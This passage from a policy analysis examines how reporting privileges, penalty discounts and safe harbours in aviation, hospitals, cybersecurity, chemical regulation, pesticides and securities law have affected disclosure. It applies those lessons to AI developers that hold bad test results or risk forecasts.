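The pilot has two kinds of protection. A regulation bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can investigate and record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. To avoid the penalty, the pilot must prove that the report went to NASA within ten days and must have no other finding of a violation in the previous five years, and the violation must have been inadvertent. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports on, with the names attached, to the Justice Department or to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates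 accidents.

A bar on using the reports seems to matter more than a waiver of penalties. Reynard, who was the system's director when he wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, thought that a reporting scheme might succeed without the waiver but not without the bar.

### How much protection did pilots need?

The original waiver was broader, covering everyone involved in an incident if any one of them had reported it, and people could benefit from it repeatedly. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

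The system's defenders replied that only about 3 per cent of reports concerned enforcement matters. They also blamed the FAA for some of the blocked cases, because in about 28 per cent of them it had missed the 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether anyone had filed a report. The two sides compromised on a waiver that protected only the person who filed, and only for a first violation. The FAA could also finish its investigation and keep a record of the result.

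Eisenbraun worried that people who had used up their waiver would stop reporting. Some may have, but the number of reports kept growing, from more than 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million in total. People kept reporting after the FAA considerably reduced the protection, so the original waiver was probably more generous than it needed to be.

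The growth in reports exaggerates the change in pilots' willingness to file them. There are many more flights than in 1979, and the number of reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. Airlines also now forward reports that employees have already filed in the companies' own schemes.

### Protected reporting inside airlines

The airlines' schemes are called Aviation Safety Action Programs. An employee reports a mistake to the airline, and a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report and what to do about it. If the committee accepts it, the employee might receive extra training instead of a penalty. By 2009, 73 airlines had such a programme.

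The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) found that the airlines benefited much more from the programme than the regulator did. The airlines kept the reports, and the FAA's inspectors sent headquarters quarterly summaries that typically gave the number of reports but not what they were about. The confidentiality rules prevented even the auditors from seeing the airlines' data. Thousands of people can therefore report under such a programme without the regulator learning much.

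The audit began with a complaint about the death of a mechanic in El Paso, who was killed in January 2006 while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots filed a report within 24 hours and the committee accepted it, although the FAA would have learned of a fatal accident anyway. The FAA's representative on the committee had flown for the same airline. The pilots received warning letters. NASA's system would have excluded the report, and the auditors recommended the same rule for the airlines.

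Pilots thought the reporting programmes protected them too little. Those at Delta, American, Comair and US Airways withdrew at various times in disputes over how the airlines treated people who had reported. Many considered extra training a punishment. They also disagreed with the airlines about whether a company could discipline a pilot for an incident it had learned about from another source.

The FAA counted 1,234 incidents in 2009 in which planes flew too close together or air traffic controllers broke other rules. The next year, as it began encouraging controllers to report without fear of reprisal, it counted 1,887, according to the Durango Herald. The number barely changed in 2011, then more than doubled, from 1,895 to 4,394, as the FAA introduced software that detected such incidents from radar. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* noted that government auditors doubted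 whether better reporting explained the whole increase. Still, the software probably found many incidents that controllers had not reported, even with protection.

A drop in reports is just as hard to interpret. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, according to its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The review lists safer flying and lower participation as possible explanations.

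Regulators also have to use the data they receive. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB found that the FAA's failure to review its available data regularly was part of the probable cause. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told Congress that the FAA and the Army had also failed to share and analyze data proactively. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, the board heard that air traffic managers had often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad. Half a century of protected reporting had not removed this pressure from managers.

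### Hospitals

Congress tried to bring aviation's approach to medicine with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. Doctors and hospitals were reluctant to write down what had gone wrong because a patient's lawyer could obtain the document in discovery.

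Under the Act, a hospital collects reports and analyses of errors in a separate internal system and sends them to a patient safety organisation, a private body that the federal health department has listed. The organisation compares cases from several hospitals and advises them on preventing errors. Patients who sue generally cannot obtain this material or use it in court, and anyone who improperly discloses it can be fined. The hospital remains liable for any injury the errors cause, and the Act does not reduce any official penalty, unlike the FAA's waiver.

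The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original records, and a hospital cannot protect a document by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. The main dispute has been over reports that state law already requires. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's highest court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold the kind of incident report that state regulations required it to keep. The federal health department took a similar position in 2016. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's highest court went further, holding that the Act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse medical incidents.

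These rulings make sense if the privilege is meant to produce information that would not otherwise exist, since a hospital needs no extra incentive to write a report the law already requires. But the rulings also require hospitals to separate legally required documents from privileged ones, and a hospital that does this incorrectly may lose the privilege it expected.

The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59 per cent of general hospitals treating Medicare patients worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those found it valuable, and 80 per cent said its feedback had helped prevent further harm. Many of the hospitals that did not participate thought it would duplicate their existing work. The privilege was not the only incentive to participate, because federal health insurance rules also gave larger hospitals a reason to join or adopt an alternative.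 The national database meant to combine the reports did not publish its first data until 2019.

Even when a hospital participates, its staff may report little. In 2012 the inspector general found that hospitals' incident systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff had often not recognised what happened as something to report, a problem that legal protection does not address. A later review, published in 2025, found that hospitals still failed to capture half of such harm. The two reviews are not directly comparable, but both suggest that fear of lawsuits is only part of the problem.

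### The year-2000 date change

In the late 1990s, companies needed to know whether their suppliers' computers would fail when the date changed from 1999 to 2000. Many suppliers gave vague answers on their lawyers' advice, because a statement that turned out to be wrong could lead to a lawsuit.

The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 gave companies two protections. If a company labelled a statement as a year-2000 readiness disclosure, an opponent in a civil case generally could not use the statement to prove that its contents were true. A company was also generally not liable for a false statement about its readiness unless the plaintiff showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company had known the statement was false, meant to deceive or been reckless. The law also let the government gather information for its own preparations without releasing it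 to the public or to litigants. A customer whose systems failed could still sue over the failure, although a separate law limited such lawsuits in 1999.

Companies disclosed a great deal before the deadline, but there is no good way to tell how much of this was due to the Act. In August 1998, two months before the Act became law, the US securities regulator had told public companies what they must disclose about their year-2000 problems. Customers were also refusing to renew contracts without an answer. Most importantly, almost every company had the same problem, so admitting to it was not especially embarrassing, and everyone knew the deadline for fixing it. These conditions rarely hold for a developer with a bad test result.

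### Sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address a hacker is using. A company removes personal information that is unrelated to the threat and sends the rest to the Department of Homeland Security, whose automated system passes it to other participants within minutes. Nobody can sue the company for sharing in accordance with the Act. The information is exempt from public records requests, and the Act restricts how regulators can use it against the sender. Customers whose data is stolen by hackers can still sue the company over its poor security.

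Many organisations signed up to receive information, but few sent any. The news site Nextgov reported in 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing. The department's inspector general later found that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93 per cent. A major reason was that one federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, so the drop does not show that companies' interest fell as sharply. An earlier inspection found that the information often lacked the context recipients needed to act on it.

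These figures understate the law's effect because the government does not count what companies share directly with each other or through industry groups, which the law also protects. But the figures suggest that protection cannot make up for a system that gives contributors little in return, because a company could receive everyone else's warnings without sending any of its own.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until the end of January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026, so any protection after that date depends on a further renewal. Companies that share information automatically need to know they will still be protected next month, and short extensions make this difficult.

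### Does a reporting privilege hide evidence from victims?

Patients' lawyers object that a privilege conceals the best evidence. A medical chart may show that a patient received the wrong dose, which may prove that one nurse was careless. But the hospital's analysis may show that the same mistake had happened four times and that managers had put off fixing the problem, which could show that the hospital was careless too.

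Defenders reply that patients lose nothing they would otherwise have had. They can still obtain the original records, question witnesses and hire experts, and the hospital might never have written the analysis without the privilege. The legal advice Meta's researchers said they had received suggests this concern is realistic.

This reply works best when the original records are enough to reconstruct what happened. Vioxx is a harder case. Patients' lawyers found the count of deaths that Merck had been slow to give the FDA. Under a privilege modelled on the hospital law, Merck might have argued that the count was privileged because the company had prepared it for protected reporting. An expert could still have repeated the count from the trial records, but only after someone had realised that it was worth doing. A later count also could not have shown what Merck knew and when. Merck had made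 its count without any privilege, so protecting it would have deprived patients of evidence without producing any new information.

A well-designed privilege would therefore cover the copy sent to the recipient and any analysis created specifically for that recipient, but not the underlying test data or studies the developer produced for its own purposes. Developers would have an incentive to stretch the definition, as hospitals do, so courts would need to be able to inspect disputed documents privately.

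### What changes when a company reports on its main product

The pilots' reporting system succeeded under unusually favourable conditions, few of which would apply to a company with a bad result about its main product. NASA, which received the pilots' reports, had no power to punish them. A drug or car company's report will do little good unless it reaches the regulator that can restrict the product. An independent body could remove the company's name first, as NASA does with pilots, but this works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. If only one company sells a drug, or only a few develop the most capable AI models, a useful description of the danger will probably identify the product.

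NASA's reports also come from individuals, not businesses, as the agency told the White House budget office in 2025. Pilots report small mistakes frequently, and they learn from experience that they get the protection they were promised. A company's lawyers and executives will decide what to send, and they may face a disastrous test result only once in a decade. Engineers could report individually, but they have more to fear from their employer than from the regulator. The FAA's waiver does not stop an airline from dismissing a pilot, so engineers would need protection from retaliation as well as a waiver.

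Pilots also get something useful back for reporting. NASA thanks them, publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from their reports, and had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. Reading about someone else's mistake may help a pilot avoid a fatal one. A company could learn from its competitors' reports too, but it may value those lessons less than keeping its own weaknesses secret. As with cyber threats, it could also benefit from others' reports without contributing its own.

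The greatest difference is in the stakes. Reynard pointed out that most aviation incidents create no liability because nobody was hurt. The pilot has little to lose by reporting and gains some protection against a fine or suspension. The developer in the earlier example faces $50 million in expected damages if it stays silent. Even if a privilege worked perfectly, so that disclosure gave plaintiffs no help, a developer that disclosed would face the same expected damages plus $20 million from the regulator's response. The privilege would reduce the cost of disclosure from $220 million to $70 million, but staying silent would still cost $20 million less.

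A privilege could be much more useful alongside a duty to disclose. If concealment had a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a penalty of more than $200 million would be enough to make the developer report, compared with $1.7 billion without the privilege. Unconditional immunity would lower the necessary penalty by the same amount, but injured people would get nothing, while under the privilege they could still expect to collect $50 million. The calculation somewhat overstates the privilege's benefit, because a regulator that acts on a report will often have to warn the public, and injured people will learn from the warning whom to sue.

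## Did reduced penalties bring out hidden studies of chemicals?

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduced its penalties to small, fixed amounts for chemical companies that handed over studies they had failed to report when required. The agency received more than 10,000 studies and reports, which makes this the closest precedent for a safe harbour covering developers who share test data.

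Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The information need not prove the risk. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that the provision responded to a concern that manufacturers were slow to disclose dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers.

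By 1990 the EPA had learned from enforcement cases that some companies were not reporting worrying animal studies because they had weighed them against other evidence or decided that nobody was exposed to the chemical. The companies complained that the agency had changed its reading of the law, and that its penalties discouraged them from looking through old files. The legal maximum was $25,000 a day for each violation, so a company that searched its files and found a single study it had withheld for a year could in theory owe more than $9 million.

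### A price list for late studies

The EPA responded by offering companies fixed penalties. Under its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that signed up agreed to search its files and pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other late study, up to a total of $1 million. A senior official had to certify that the final list was accurate and complete. If the company wrongly left out a study, it would face the ordinary penalties for that study. The agency also said it would actively pursue companies that stayed out of the programme.

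Payment settled only the EPA's own claims over late reporting. People could still sue over harm a chemical had caused, and the public could see a copy of each study with trade secrets removed. The original agreement also required companies to accept that every study they submitted was a violation, which was a problem for any company expecting a lawsuit. In April the EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) let companies take part without admitting or denying a violation. The agency also moved the deadline for submitting studies from October 1991 to February 1992, with extensions for companies that had large archives and had already started sending material. It promised a guide based on about 150 earlier submissions to help companies decide what to report.

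More than 100 companies took part and paid about $22 million in penalties. That is roughly $2,000 per study, a third of the lower listed penalty, presumably because the companies with the most studies to submit reached the cap. The EPA Alumni Association counts a little over 20,000 substantial-risk notices of all kinds since 1977. If that total includes the programme's submissions, they make up around half of all the notices the agency has received under section 8(e).

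The cap on penalties probably led to many of the submissions. A company reached it with 167 animal studies, and after that each additional study was free. Without the cap, a fixed penalty per study would have given the companies with the most to disclose a reason to stop searching early. But a cap also makes trivial submissions free. The EPA said it did not want companies to adopt a "data dump" strategy, but a cautious lawyer would have recommended one to a client at the cap. The number of studies therefore overstates how much danger the programme revealed.

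The duty to report and the threat of penalties mattered too, because a discount would not attract a company that expected no penalty. The EPA had recently brought cases under the section, so companies had reason to expect more, and the deadline meant they could not wait to see whether more came. Nobody can separate the effects of these features, because the agency introduced them together and ran the programme once.

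Companies may also have come forward because they had little to fear from the regulator. The EPA sorted the studies by level of concern, but it rarely restricted a chemical. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had used the act to control only nine chemicals in almost 18 years. To restrict a chemical, EPA officials had to show that its risk was unreasonable, which they believed required an extensive cost-benefit analysis, and choose the least burdensome rule that would address the risk. In the earlier model, R was close to zero for most of these studies. The same offer might fail if the regulator could quickly take a product off the market.

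Plaintiffs could not make full use of the studies either. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, companies have claimed confidentiality for some of the information in more than a quarter of all substantial-risk notices, and four-fifths of those claims covered the identity of the chemical. A study showing tumours in rats is of little use to a sick worker who cannot find out which chemical was tested. Companies in the 1991 programme could make such claims if they justified them and supplied a generic name for the chemical.

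The programme recovered old studies but gave companies no reason to run new ones. GAO found that fewer than half of the notices companies sent the EPA before making a new chemical contained any toxicity data, so the agency had to predict a chemical's dangers by comparing it with others of similar structure. In 1990 the agency allowed one such chemical through without controls because it expected little exposure. The next year a second manufacturer gave notice of the same chemical and included test results, which showed a vapour pressure 100 times higher than the agency had predicted. Workers could therefore inhale far more of the chemical, and the EPA proposed restrictions. The agency refused to allow production of about 2 per cent of new chemicals until the company had done more tests, and those cases accounted for 80 per cent of the test data it obtained through its reviews.

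### What DuPont left out

Nobody knows how many studies stayed in company files after 1992, but at least one important finding did. DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981, after hearing from its supplier, 3M, that PFOA might cause eye defects in unborn rats, DuPont tested the blood of pregnant employees and found that the chemical had passed from a mother to her baby. In 1984 it detected PFOA in local drinking water. It did not report either result to the EPA at the time.

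The blood result concerned humans, so under the 1991 programme DuPont could have settled its late reporting for $15,000, but it did not hand the result over. DuPont later maintained that the law had not required it to report the information, and if its lawyers believed that in 1991, they would have seen no offence to settle. But a company in its position also had to consider much more serious consequences than a fine. The result could have alarmed its workforce, led to questions about the drinking water and given the plant's neighbours grounds to sue, and the programme offered no relief from any of these.

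The information came out through a lawsuit that Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill, brought against the company in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained many internal documents through discovery and sent the most important ones to the EPA in March 2001, twenty years after the blood tests. The agency brought a case in 2004. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The EPA described the penalty as the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case. At $25,000 a day, DuPont could have been penalized about $180 million for not reporting the blood result alone for two decades, ignoring any time limit on penalties.

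Damages claims cost the company far more. Residents who had drunk the water brought a class action, and the 2004 settlement paid for a health study of about 69,000 people. A panel of scientists used the study to identify probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed to pay $671 million, around 65 times the EPA's penalty, to settle about 3,550 claims. Liability may have been one reason DuPont stayed silent in 1981, but it later led to the disclosure of the documents, and then to research that neither the company nor the regulator had carried out. The residents were unusually well placed to sue because they could trace the pollution to one plant, which most victims of widespread pollution cannot do.

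### The general discount for confessing

The EPA extended the self-reporting discount from chemical studies to almost all environmental violations. It had encouraged companies to audit themselves since 1986. In December 1995 it added a firm promise of lower penalties, and it revised the terms in 2000. Penalties normally have two parts, one that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law and one that punishes it. A company can avoid the punitive part entirely if it finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. If it found the violation by chance, it can still have that part cut by 75 per cent. The company must come forward before an inspector or a plaintiff would have found the problem.

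The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger, so companies cannot get reduced penalties for the disclosures a regulator most needs. The exclusion is understandable, because a regulator would struggle to justify forgiving a company that had poisoned a town. The policy also covers only violations, and Wagner has shown that US environmental law often excuses companies from monitoring or reporting the harm they do, so much of that harm breaks no rule.

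Many states went further. Oregon passed the first environmental audit privilege law in 1993, and more than 20 states soon had such a law. Some laws kept audit reports from regulators and plaintiffs, some gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they reported, and some did both. The EPA objected that privileges would hide evidence and pressed several states to narrow their laws by threatening their authority to run federal environmental programmes.

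The EPA presented the number of disclosures as proof that its policy worked. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) questioned this by comparing the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA detected through ordinary enforcement. The policy seemed to have encouraged some companies to audit themselves, but the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and many concerned missing or late paperwork. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors look for serious violations and so tend to find them. Companies may also have corrected some serious problems without telling anyone, which would be good for the environment but would give the regulator no information.

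Minor disclosures can still be useful if the regulator needs complete records. Around 2000 the EPA offered small penalties to companies that had failed to report releases of nitrate compounds to a public inventory of pollution. According to the EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*, nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities and paid a little over $1.4 million in total, and the reporting rate rose from 60 to 98 per cent. This is one of the few cases with an estimate of the share of missing information that reduced penalties recovered. It was also an easy case, because the reports were routine and an honest one was unlikely to end a product's sales.

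### Do firms confess only when an inspector is near?

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, used data on disclosures and past enforcement to examine which facilities used the audit policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for violations they reported. The link with enforcement could partly reflect the regulators' choice of targets, since a facility with many violations attracts inspectors and also has more to disclose. Even so, both findings fit what happened in 1991, when the EPA combined reduced penalties with a threat.

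In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) found a similar pattern among US facilities that handle hazardous waste. Those that regulators inspected often were more likely to disclose than those that could expect few visits. Facilities that disclosed were then less likely to be on the inspectors' list, a benefit the policy had not promised, and those with poor compliance records benefited more than those with good ones. A company could therefore report a paperwork error in the hope of keeping inspectors from finding something worse.

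In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that disclosed violations. Those facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny seemed justified on average, though some may still have confessed strategically to avoid scrutiny. A company that has just hired a competent environmental manager might also disclose more and pollute less without either causing the other.

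A related 2010 study by Short and Toffel examined whether facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators watched them closely, but less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. Regulators want companies to keep looking for problems as well as hand over existing test data, and a threat may be a good way to get the data but a poor way to create that lasting habit.

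Recent figures suggest that companies are using the EPA's discount less. In the 2025 financial year the agency received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering violations at 957 facilities (EPA 2026), compared with more than 1,900 facilities in 2019 (EPA 2025). One company with many sites can change the total considerably, so two years do not establish a trend. The EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases in 2025, the most in nine years, so the number of enforcement cases does not explain the fall. Companies may care more about what a case costs them. EDGI, a group that monitors the agency, calculated in *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release* that cases from the Trump administration's first year required companies to spend $2.48 billion on compliance, compared with $2.68 billion the year before.

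The EPA's approach to penalties has also changed. In January 2025, three days before the change of administration, it issued its *Interim Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy* (2025), which staff use to calculate penalties for breaking the rules on new and existing chemicals. By then, inflation adjustments had raised the maximum penalty to just under $50,000 a day. In December 2025 the enforcement office told staff to take a "compliance first" approach, which favours quick, cooperative solutions. If Short and Toffel are right, companies should disclose fewer violations under gentler enforcement, because they have less to gain from a discount on a penalty they do not expect to pay.

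### Pesticides and the Roundup decision

The rules on pesticides are much stricter than those on industrial chemicals. Before a manufacturer can sell a product, it must submit safety tests and a proposed label, and the EPA must find that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health. After approval, the manufacturer must still report additional factual information about unreasonable adverse effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*. Until 2026 most courts also let injured people sue over inadequate warnings, so a manufacturer that kept quiet about a danger risked damages as well as a penalty.

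John Durnell brought one of these lawsuits. He had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Monsanto, Roundup's manufacturer, now owned by Bayer, for failing to warn him about the weedkiller's active ingredient, glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015, but the EPA has repeatedly concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer and has never required a cancer warning. A Missouri jury awarded Durnell $1.25 million.

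On 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. Federal law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a manufacturer must use its EPA-approved label until the agency approves or requires another, so a jury that punishes the company for omitting a cancer warning is adding a requirement. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that federal law already prohibits labels without adequate warnings and that Missouri was enforcing the same rule. She pointed out that under the statute, a pesticide's registration is only initial evidence that its label complies, and is no defence to a charge of inadequate labelling.

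The justices also disagreed about how the EPA would learn of new dangers. Durnell had argued that evidence may emerge after the agency approves a label. The majority answered that manufacturers must report such evidence or face civil and criminal penalties, that the EPA can demand more data, and that anyone can petition it to act. Jackson thought that lawsuits had a "salutary information-forcing effect", because a manufacturer that might have to pay for injuries has reason to keep track of them. Neither side cited measurements, but experience with section 8(e) gives some reason to doubt the majority's answer. DuPont also faced penalties if it failed to report, yet its documents emerged through a lawsuit.

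The decision weakens the incentive to disclose because it protects manufacturers whether or not they were candid with the regulator. Unlike Merck in the Fosamax litigation, Monsanto did not have to show that it had fully informed the regulator. The Court left it to the EPA to punish manufacturers that withhold information. Its main precedent was *Riegel*, which gave makers of medical devices similarly unconditional protection.

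The effect on the developer in the earlier example depends on how much of its liability comes from failure-to-warn claims. If they account for four-fifths of it, removing them cuts the expected cost of silence from $50 million to $10 million and the cost of disclosure from $220 million to $60 million. Silence is still cheaper, but by $50 million instead of $170 million. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a penalty of more than $500 million would now be enough to make the developer disclose. The civil penalty for breaking the pesticide law is about $25,000 per offence, and the maximum criminal penalty for a manufacturer that knowingly breaks it is a $50,000 fine and a year in prison. The EPA can also cancel a product's registration, which would cost a manufacturer far more, but it would first have to learn what the manufacturer knew.

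The Supreme Court's decision gives manufacturers a new reason to send the EPA some kinds of data. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims*, reads the decision as protecting a label at least where the agency has examined the risk. It expects the defence to be stronger the more closely the agency has looked, and advises manufacturers to supply studies showing that a risk is low. A company with reassuring results would be wise to follow this advice. A company with a worrying result might also send it if the EPA had never considered the hazard, since the agency might decide against a warning, which would strengthen the company's defence. But if the EPA has already examined the hazard and required no warning, as with glyphosate and cancer, the company is already protected, and sending a worrying result can only put that protection at risk.

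Plaintiffs can still sue, and use discovery, on other grounds such as defective design. Emails disclosed in earlier Roundup cases showed Monsanto scientists discussing ghost-writing research papers on glyphosate, a practice the company denied. But failure to warn had been the most successful claim, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), and lawyers who work for a share of the damages will take fewer cases without it. Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, and some 69,000 were still pending in July. Immediately after the ruling, Representatives Chellie Pingree and Thomas Massie introduced a bill to reverse it, but The Regulatory Review gave the bill no chance of passing.

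## Can a safe harbour draw out forecasts when the forecasts are uncertain?

The studies that chemical companies gave the EPA described effects that had already occurred, such as tumours in rats, whereas capability forecasts concern models that nobody has built yet.

A test result records what a product did under stated conditions, such as how many rats developed tumours. It can mislead if the test was poor, but somebody else can repeat the test. A forecast is a judgement about the future, so a careful and honest developer can still get it wrong. A forecast is also easier to make vague. A developer can write that its next model "may pose elevated risks" without saying which risks or how likely they are.

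Forecasts also carry a legal risk. In a negligence case the plaintiff usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a written forecast can prove that the developer foresaw it. People may accuse the developer of misleading them if its estimate of a danger is too low, or of going ahead anyway if the estimate is high and the danger materialises. US securities law has a well-tested protection against claims of misleading people, but it does little against claims of going ahead despite a high estimate.

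### The 1995 safe harbour for company forecasts

Publicly traded companies often forecast their sales and profits. When results fall short, the share price can drop within hours, and investors who bought at the higher price may sue, claiming that the forecast was fraudulent. Before 1995, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, protected forecasts that had a reasonable basis, but only in certain documents filed with the agency. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 extended protection to press releases and spoken statements.

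The Act protects companies that make forecasts in two main ways. A company is protected if it labels the statement as a forecast and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the results differ. Even without such warnings, it is protected unless investors prove that an executive officer who made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading, so proof of carelessness is not enough.

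Congress excluded situations in which buyers have little history to go on or sellers have strong reasons to exaggerate. The safe harbour does not cover forecasts made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public or a tender offer (a public bid to buy out shareholders). It also excludes formal financial statements, issuers of penny stock, and companies that a court or agency found to have broken the antifraud rules in the previous three years.

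A company that qualifies has no duty under the Act to update a forecast. If it asks for judgment on the ground that the safe harbour applies, the court must pause most discovery while it decides. The safe harbour covers only private lawsuits under the securities statute, so the SEC can still bring its own case, and somebody injured by the company's product can still sue. To qualify, a company must already be filing reports with the SEC, so a privately held AI developer would not be covered.

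### What counts as a meaningful warning

The leading case on the warnings route is the Seventh Circuit's *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004). In November 2001 Baxter, a medical products company, forecast 2002 revenue growth in the "low teens" and earnings-per-share growth in the "mid teens". It repeated the forecast until July 2002, when its shares fell from $43 to $32 after disappointing results. Investors claimed that Baxter had known the forecast was too optimistic. They alleged, among other things, that its kidney-care division had missed internal budgets for years, that it had closed its cheapest plants for dialysis products, and that a sterility failure had cost it more than $10 million.

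Baxter had attached a long list of warnings about competition, exchange rates, manufacturing capacity and regulation. The trial judge thought this sufficient and dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that a company need not predict what will go wrong, but it must name what it regards as the main risks when it makes the forecast. Nobody could tell whether Baxter had done so without looking at its internal records. Its warnings had also stayed the same after the plants closed and the sterility failure occurred.

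Easterbrook considered how Baxter could have been more informative. It could have disclosed its assumptions, but competitors would have learned as much from them as investors did. It could also have published a range, such as growth of 8 to 18 per cent, with the probability of a result near either end. He thought a range would have helped professional investors a good deal, though he doubted that a company could always put probabilities on single events, such as whether Congress would change the rules on paying for drugs. The Act required none of this, and one reason Easterbrook gave for not demanding it was that "undue complexity would lead issuers to shut up".

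Business groups thought the ruling had ruined the safe harbour, because a company loses much of the benefit if it must go through discovery to prove its warnings were good enough. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Baxter International Inc. v. Asher* (2005) said the ruling "eviscerates" the law, but the Supreme Court declined to review it. About two years later, a lawyer at Paul Weiss wrote that the safe harbour had not died as feared.

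One reason is that a company with poor warnings can fall back on the knowledge route. American Express did so in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a case about its investments in risky corporate debt. In May 2001 it reported a $182 million loss on them and, as Casemine's *Safe Harbor Protections under PSLRA* recounts, forecast "substantially lower" losses for the rest of the year. Investors sued when the forecast proved wrong. Dykema's *New Guidance for Protecting Forward-Looking Statements* reports that the company had reused the warnings from its previous report despite the loss. The federal appeals court in New York held that the warnings were not meaningful. It called the rest a "close case" but dismissed the lawsuit because the investors had not alleged enough facts to show that the company knew its forecast was false.

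Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA* describes the routes as separate alternatives, so a company needs to succeed on only one. Read literally, this could protect a deliberate lie that comes with good warnings. One federal appeals court indicated in 1999 that a company's knowledge is irrelevant on the warnings route, while other courts have refused to protect forecasts that the company knew were false.

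The knowledge route is valuable to companies largely because investors can't use discovery to find out what executives knew until they have already described it. Anyone who suspected an AI developer of reporting a lower risk than it believed would face the same difficulty.

### Did companies forecast more?

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, compared forecasts by computer hardware, software and drug companies before and after the Act. Afterwards, more companies forecast earnings and sales, they did so more often, and their forecasts were not noticeably less accurate. This is the most direct evidence that a safe harbour can lead companies to share more forecasts.

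This evidence is not conclusive, because the Act covered all listed companies at once and left no unprotected group for comparison. The technology boom of the late 1990s also gave these firms more good news to predict. Later increases are even harder to credit to the Act, because from October 2000 the SEC stopped companies from briefing favoured analysts in private, so a company that wanted to guide the market had to do it publicly.

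Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that when listing risks in these warnings was voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. When the SEC made the lists compulsory, the other companies' disclosures improved and the gap narrowed. This fits the earlier model, in which a safe harbour influences only developers at risk of liability. It also suggests that a legal duty to disclose can influence the rest.

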